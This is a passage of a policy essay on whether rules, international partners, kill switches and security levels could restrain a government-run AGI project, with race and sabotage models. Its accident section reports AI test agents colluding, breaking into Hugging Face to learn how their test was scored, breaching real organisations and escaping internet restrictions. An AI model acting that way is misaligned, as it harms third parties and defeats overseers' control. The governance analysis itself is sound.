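| Power | Possible restraint | How a president might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Commanding the models | Models refuse unlawful orders, and several bodies must approve sensitive uses | Retrain the models, or appoint people who always approve |
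| Hiding what users ask the models to do | Auditors and a congressional committee can read permanent records | Restrict access to the records, or run an unrecorded copy |
| Selling and spending | Competing firms sell access, and Congress votes the budget | Keep the best model back, or live off the revenue |
| Continuing despite danger | Staff, a board or foreign governments can halt the work | Replace the staff, or move to other data centres |

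Since 1978, United States officials have needed a special court's permission for certain kinds of secret wiretapping. Between 1979 and 2012, the court rejected about a dozen of some 34,000 applications. Officials may have prepared their applications well and withdrawn weak ones, but judges who hear only the government's side can also get used to approving them.

In 2001 President George W. Bush let the NSA intercept some communications without the required court approval. The few members of Congress who knew could not discuss the programme with their staff, and the public learned of it only in 2005. Bush did change the programme in 2004, after senior Justice Department officials prepared to resign. The threat of resignation constrained him when the approval rule had not, but there would be no such threat if AI did those officials' jobs.

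An AI project could build the approval rule into its machines, so that a model starts a sensitive operation only after officials in different branches of government enter their codes. But somebody would have to define "sensitive", and officials could avoid triggering the rule by dividing a forbidden operation into routine-looking tasks, like those in Hall's experiments. An auditor with a complete record of requests might still notice the pattern.

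Selling access through competing firms, as Hadshar and Davidson suggest, would give courts, journalists and opposition parties capable AI to examine the government's AI. This would help most if the firms received new models soon after the project did. Revenue from these sales could weaken Congress's control over the project, since Congress restrains agencies partly by voting their budgets. Agencies must generally hand their income to the Treasury unless Congress lets them keep it, and Congress should be slow to grant an AI project that exception. Even control of the budget means little if legislators do not know what they are funding, as with the Manhattan Project, which Congress funded while only a handful of its members knew what it was.

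### AI that refuses unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that governments should use only AI agents that refuse to break the law. Such an agent would be loyal to the person it works for, but only within legal limits. The paper contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which avoids breaking the law only when getting caught might hurt its boss.

One hypothetical set in 2032 illustrates the danger of AI agents that obey illegal orders. A president who is losing an election secretly orders military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human soldiers would have had a duty to disobey that order, even if the president were immune from prosecution.

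Punishing the government afterwards would be a poor substitute for preventing the harm. Suppose a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue the agent, because the law covers only persons, and the state might be immune. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want to test agents before the government deploys them and bar those that fail from sensitive jobs, much as the FBI generally refuses to hire convicted felons.

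Nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI system will pass such a test honestly and keep obeying the law afterwards. It is also unclear what obeying the law should mean. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, ask whether a model should follow a law's exact words or its purpose, and warn that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many laws depend on a person's intent, a concept that is hard to apply to a machine. An action that is harmless when one person takes it may be harmful when AI takes it at enormous speed and scale.

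These puzzles matter less in the clearest cases, since a model doesn't need a theory of legal interpretation to refuse to murder a political candidate. But leaders who seize power often claim legal authority, for example by declaring an emergency. A model could base its answer on what it expects a court to decide, but this would help only while the courts stayed independent. Such a model would also have to obey an oppressive law that a legislature had properly passed. In 1933 the German parliament voted to let Hitler's government make laws without it.

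The government could also retrain its models to stop refusing, so someone outside the chain of command would have to check which version was running.

### What happened to civilian control of nuclear weapons

The United States has tried before to put a powerful new military technology under special rules. In 1946 Congress took the atomic bomb programme away from the army and gave it to the Atomic Energy Commission, five civilians whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. Congress also set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, and required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed".

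At first the rules kept atomic bombs under civilian control. In 1948, during the Berlin blockade, the armed forces asked for custody of them and President Truman refused. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let the president order the Atomic Energy Commission to hand weapons over, and in 1951, during the Korean War, Truman sent nine bombs to the Air Force. By the early 1960s the armed forces held most of the stockpile. Presidents could transfer the weapons without abolishing civilian control because the law had always contained this exception. An AI project's charter would probably have an emergency exception too.

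Secrecy weakened oversight even where the law gave overseers access. In its early years the Joint Committee chose not to ask how many bombs the country had, for fear of leaks, so members voted on a programme without knowing its size. In 1949 the commission's scientific advisers and three of its five commissioners advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman overruled them in January 1950 after an almost entirely secret debate. The Joint Committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, had pressed hard for the bomb, so the committee did not restrain the programme, and citizens who might have objected knew too little to do so.

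Secrecy also hid misconduct. In 1947 a commission official told staff to keep secret any documents about radiation experiments on people that might cause bad publicity or lawsuits. Much of the story came out only in the 1990s.

The Joint Committee's best work shows that informed overseers can help improve safeguards. Members who visited NATO bases in 1960 found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft with very little to stop an unauthorised launch. They pressed for better protection, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in Europe. The locks made a rule against unauthorised use much harder to break, but they did not restrain the president, who can still order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval.

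Congress abolished the commission in 1974, partly because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and abolished the Joint Committee in 1977. Hastings-Woodhouse's separate safety board would avoid the commission's conflict of interest. But a government with nuclear weapons is easier to bind with rules than one with advanced AI, because a president cannot use nuclear weapons to arrest legislators or replace a ministry's staff. Rules only partly restrained presidents who had nuclear weapons, and they would probably restrain a president with an automated army even less.

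### Giving other governments a vote

Foreign governments might be able to restrain a president if domestic bodies cannot. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that giving other countries influence over just a few decisions would be enough to make a project much safer. The United States would decide everything else, which should make the plan less bureaucratic and more acceptable to Washington.

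Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) suggests nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to the chip supply chain. China could join later. Taiwan would not be a founder, because its presence might keep China out.

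The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. Non-member countries that also stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to some of the project's models, a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

Votes would depend on shares. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that kept the rules, leaving 23 percent for later investors. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Releasing weights, deploying a model or choosing the basic values to train into it would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need five of the other eight founders.

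Without the founders' rule, the United States might be able to make every major decision alone, because companies could buy shares but would get no votes. If they bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5 percent, which is just over two-thirds. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions but leaves out the founders' rule.

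The model for the plan is Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies founded it in 1964, only two years after Congress passed the necessary law. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, but important decisions needed a further 12.5 percentage points from other members. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

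The United States could have built a satellite system alone, but it chose partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to accept ground stations on their territory. It also promised to renegotiate the agreement, and from 1973 the new one capped the US vote at 40 percent.

Intelsat is evidence that a dominant country can honour a promise to give up control. But that promise was easier to keep than one about AGI would be, because losing votes at Intelsat did not threaten American security and the armed forces had their own satellites. Forethought recognises that AGI matters much more to the military, and leaves open whether anyone could enforce an agreement against a member that had gained a decisive advantage.

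Forethought nevertheless thinks the plan might be feasible, because allies could offer money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, which gives them more leverage than they had over satellites. Forethought expects Washington to be more willing to agree if its leaders believe AI may soon improve itself very rapidly, but thinks they probably won't believe this. The author has also become less sure that the project is desirable, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe.

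### Keys in other hands

The project would enforce its rules partly with technology. Half its data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the weights so that unlocking them would take at least two-thirds of the founders.

One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and six determine a more complicated curve, a polynomial of degree five. The project would choose a random curve of this kind that crossed the vertical axis at a height equal to the key. Each of the nine founders would receive a different point on the curve. Any six could combine their points to reconstruct the curve and read the key. Five would learn nothing about the key, because every possible key fits some curve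 through their five points.

The mathematics is reliable, but it protects only an encrypted copy of the weights. Computers normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and half of those computers would be in the United States. Officials who seized a running data centre might be able to copy the weights before a foreign leader used the kill switch. Forethought also admits that the United States might reject the switches. Its milder alternative would let each founder destroy only the chips it owned, so the other founders could not destroy the American ones.

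### Whether a rule can replace a rival

Hadshar and Davidson's objection applies to all these plans. A government can repeal a rule more easily than it can remove a rival with its own models, staff and customers. The difference is limited, though, because domestic rivals depend on laws that the government can change or exploit. For example, the Commerce Department took Anthropic's leading model off the market in one evening. Foreign rivals are harder to remove, but an international project would turn some of them into partners.

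One proposal is to adopt the rules early, while the government still needs money from Congress and the skills of researchers, who could refuse to join until the safeguards were in place. No law sets such rules yet, and the White House Accord is voluntary and covers only companies. An ordinary statute might not last, because a later Congress could repeal it. A constitutional amendment would be much harder to undo, but also to adopt.

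Advanced AI could also help a government break promises it made earlier. In *Law-Following AI 3*, O'Keefe argues that lawless AI agents would make it harder to believe commitments about what anyone will do after AGI. If the project's models refused to violate a treaty, other governments would have more reason to trust the project. But they would need to inspect the models themselves, since a government planning to break the treaty would also claim that its AI was law-abiding.

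Technical locks and outside key holders can expose a broken promise and slow down anyone trying to exploit it. A president who lacked the founders' keys could order the project's staff to train a new model, but that might take months and would require the cooperation of many people who could refuse or warn others. In South Korea, a delay of a couple of hours was enough for parliament to vote against martial law. Retraining would cause less delay if AI could do it with only a few people, so the outside key holders would also need some control over the computers used for it.

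## Does government control reduce theft, misuse and international racing?

Even people who doubt that rules can bind a government might let it run the leading AI project if that made the world safer in other ways. Supporters of such a project expect a government to guard model weights better than companies do, prevent accidents and misuse, and end a race in which developers neglect safety.

### Protecting the weights

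In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) proposed five security levels (SLs) for AI developers, each adding protections to those of the level below. RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with guns.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of protection |
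|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login and basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, in guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Few people with access, and software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | Isolated storage, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
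| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, and protection equal to that for Top Secret material |

SL4 is meant to stop the kind of operation that each of the top cyber powers can carry out more than a hundred times a year, and SL5 is meant to stop the handful of operations they care about most. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

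RAND did not rate individual companies, and developers do not publish their own security levels, as the speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, points out. The speaker also says that model weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops. A developer that allows this does not meet SL2 on that point.

A government could provide protection that a company can't easily buy, such as checking job applicants against intelligence files, warning a developer about a foreign operation, and posting guards with legal authority to use force. IFP has proposed a national sprint towards SL5, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first drafted in 2026, sets requirements for data centres. But a government could give all this help to companies without nationalising them, and Anthropic obtained its Top Secret clearance while remaining private.

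Governments also lose secrets. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. In 2017 an unidentified group published hacking tools obtained from the NSA, and within weeks the WannaCry attack used one of them to infect about 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Fuchs was not the only Soviet spy on the project, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the American plutonium design.

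These cases show that state secrecy has not reliably stopped a rival state, the thief Aschenbrenner fears most. They do not prove that a government would guard weights worse than a company would, because foreign spies tried unusually hard to steal from the Manhattan Project and the NSA, and the public seldom hears about thefts an agency prevents. The experts RAND consulted also disagreed most about the highest security levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state.

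Forethought warned that a single project might attract more of those attacks. Katzke and Futerman add that the centralisation needed for extreme security would make the project easier to destroy in one military strike.

A thief may also want the methods for building the next model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that these are harder to protect than weights, because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. A rival could learn some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A government takeover that improved security around the data centre could make this kind of leak worse, because researchers who resigned in protest would take what they knew to their next employer, which might be in another country.

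### Accidents and misuse

AI can also cause harm without being stolen. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack's main purpose seemed to be to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

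Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software from Mythos 5, one of the three models, had run on 15 systems. OpenAI tightened its controls over the summer, but on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused much of the work on its most capable models.

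A government could have prevented the break-ins by running the tests on a network with no internet connection. A badly configured test would then have harmed only the test network. But the benefit comes from isolation, which a regulator could also require of private companies. Isolation also has limits, because a model that serves the public has to be online.

Compulsory reporting might have revealed Anthropic's breaches before late July, but it would not have helped during the days when OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done. A secret government project might have hidden such an incident for longer, because the public heard about the July attack from the victim, and a government could order a domestic victim to keep quiet.

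Other causes do not depend on ownership. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the reports by OpenAI and METR as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of training rewards. It also cites an incident report from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, which suggests that official testers face the same behaviour. A state project that used the same training methods would probably get similar agents. It might test them on hacking even more often, because intelligence agencies want that skill.

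An accident abroad would be more dangerous if the government owned the AI agents involved. When a company's agents break into a foreign network, officials can plausibly deny involvement, but if the agents belong to the state, the victim's government may mistake the break-in for an attack. Governments have lost control of software before. Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, spread to computers in many other countries. Reporters have traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted making it.

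The case for central control is stronger for deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen. Barnett and Scher expect that under light regulation, developers will eventually release highly capable models openly. They doubt that defensive technology could keep up, because some weapons, including biological ones, seem much easier to make than to defend against. A single American project could keep its weights private, but it could not stop Chinese developers from publishing theirs, and open-weight models soon catch up with closed ones. An American monopoly would therefore delay misuse more than prevent it, unless foreign developers also stopped publishing. The US government can also block a risky release without owning the developer, as it did with Fable 5.

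### A model of the race

A mathematical model makes it easier to examine the hope that a single project would end reckless competition. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a skill level, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winning team's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

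A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams have skills of 0.9 and 0.6, each team knows both numbers, and enmity is 0.5. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.7, its score would be 0.2. The weaker team could beat that with a safety level just below 0.4, for an expected value of almost 0.4. Letting the stronger team win would be worth only 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the weaker team would cut its precautions and win.

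The stronger team therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.6. The weaker team could then win only by cutting its own safety level below 0.3, which would be worth about as much to it as letting the stronger team win, so it has no reason to cut further. The stronger team wins, with a 40 percent chance of disaster.

The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 would lower the leader's safety level to 0.3 and raise the chance of disaster to 70 percent. If enmity stayed at 0.5 but the lead shrank from 0.3 to 0.1, the chance of disaster would be 80 percent. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a long lead gives a developer room to be careful.

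More teams usually make the race more dangerous, partly because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. The table gives the average chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's skill, even their own | Each team knows only its own skill | Every team knows every skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
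| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The danger here is lowest when teams don't know who is ahead, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to take risks. Merging five teams into two reduces the danger in every column. Merging all five into one removes it, because a team with no rivals gains nothing by hurrying.

Merging teams can also raise the chance of disaster. When skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill, only unskilled teams take risks, and an unskilled team rarely beats four others. If μ is 6 and enmity is still 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 0.5 percent with five teams and 2 percent with two.

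Enmity between teams matters as much as the number of teams. When nobody knows any team's skill, the safety level is μ / (e × n), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams. With μ at 1, five teams with an enmity of 0.4 face a 50 percent chance of disaster, as do two teams with an enmity of 1. If Washington merged four American companies into one to face a single Chinese developer, the merger would not improve safety if it made the two remaining teams hostile enough.

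The model leaves out much of what matters in a choice about nationalisation. It assumes the same enmity between every pair of teams, though American companies probably fear one another less than they fear a Chinese victory. It treats a merged team as no more skilled than a single company, so it ignores the longer lead that pooled chips might bring. Teams in the model cannot steal from, attack or negotiate with their rivals. A successful AI counts as a success even if its owner uses it to seize power. The model also assumes that a team willing to go slowly can be completely safe.

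The model also leaves out a government that regulates the teams, which one commenter suggested adding in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper. A regulator that enforced a minimum safety level could reduce the danger among American companies without merging them. It would have no power over teams abroad, so the main question becomes what those teams would do.

### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

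Katzke (who also co-wrote the soft nationalisation forecast) and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the race for the sake of argument: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They then ask how China would respond to an American project.

If the United States gained a decisive advantage, China could no longer deter an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation, so it would see the project as a threat to its survival. China might steal the results, in which case the United States would gain no lasting lead. If American security stopped the theft, China would have a reason to attack the data centres before the project finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small.

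Katzke and Futerman see only three ways out of this dilemma, none of which supports the case for racing. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The United States might keep the project secret, but the data centres, electricity use and movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might hold back because it still expected to win, but a race that close would leave no time for safety.

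A project that avoided war would still face two dangers. Its advantage would be decisive only if AI improved too suddenly for other countries to respond, which would also leave researchers little time to keep the AI under control. The few people who commanded an AI that could defeat foreign armies could also use it against their own country.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments are in a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do so. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the probability that the other side will hold back, restraint has an expected value of 10p and racing has an expected value of 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is the better choice whenever p is above about 11 percent, so inspections would not have to be perfect.

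That result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a government would need to be more than 50 percent sure of its rival's restraint before holding back. If it were worth more than 10, the government would race whatever it expected its rival to do, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Someone who believes that an American project would probably keep its AI under control and preserve democracy will choose a high number. Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about what would happen after a victory.

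Trust also requires a way to check what the other side is doing. Katzke and Futerman think satellites, whistleblowers and auditors could detect a superintelligence project because it would need the largest data centres. They concede that this would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or train with far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. Companies already train commercial models in very large data centres, so inspectors would have to find out what each training run was for.

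The same dilemma could arise without nationalisation. China would have reason to fear a private American company that was close to superintelligence, especially if China expected the US government to take the technology. A government project would make the threat more obvious and might concentrate it. But a government that ran the only American project could promise to stop and keep that promise more easily than several competing companies could.

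### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that rival states would not let a bid for dominance succeed. A state that saw a competitor approaching a decisive lead could disrupt the competitor's training runs with covert cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If the threat is credible, a national project meant to win the race would provoke sabotage before it could succeed.

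Fear of sabotage might also persuade rival states to develop AI slowly, though Barnett and Scher doubt that this arrangement would be stable. Each state would have to be able to monitor its rival's progress and interfere with it. Security would need to be at roughly SL3, strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let foreign governments in.

A project that reached SL5, the highest security level, could upset this balance. It would protect the weights from Chinese spies, but Beijing would know less about how close the project was to superintelligence and might attack on a mistaken guess. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world where states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, although they expect little misuse because AI would spread more slowly.

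Critics question whether rivals would carry out such threats. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in April 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work. Rendall and colleagues point out that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a project. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But they think either might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it had evidence that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

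The political scientist James Fearon questions whether superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage, arguing that other countries could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, China would have less reason to attack an American project, and the United States would have less reason to build one.

### How Beijing reads American companies' ties to the state

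An American project would be most provocative if China believed it was already in a race. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds the story of this race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that benefit from the story. This evidence would not reveal a secret Chinese programme. Still, Rendall and colleagues warn that China might start racing if it became convinced that the United States was already racing.

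The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts saw the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of the company's engineers inside the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let a private company's values override national security. The essay does not name the analysts, so it is hard to tell how widely officials share their view. It expected Beijing to interpret the Fable 5 restriction the same way. It also argues that when American executives compare AI to nuclear weapons, people in Beijing may take this as a statement of government policy.

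American analysts often make the same assumption about Chinese laboratories. Each government can therefore mistake the other's limited controls for a military project and tighten its own in response, even without a formal takeover on either side. The Cairo Review adds that American restrictions may push foreign customers towards Chinese open-weight models, which Washington cannot switch off. That would spread the kind of AI that is hardest for a central authority to keep from criminals.

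The two governments have begun to discuss these risks. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. China's statement the following day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

In June The Cairo Review had predicted that talks would help more with managing crises than with controlling AI development, because Washington would refuse to transfer technology through cooperation and Beijing would not accept safety as an excuse for containment. The essay recommended a narrow agenda, including incident reports, the security of model weights and advance notice of high-risk models. The incident channel fits that agenda. Rendall and colleagues also hope for joint safety research, which they think might succeed even if the two countries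 cannot agree on limits.

A channel between American and Chinese officials would be useful if AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese network. American officials could explain that a company had lost control of a test and offer to share its records. Beijing would have more reason to doubt such an explanation if the agents belonged to the American government.
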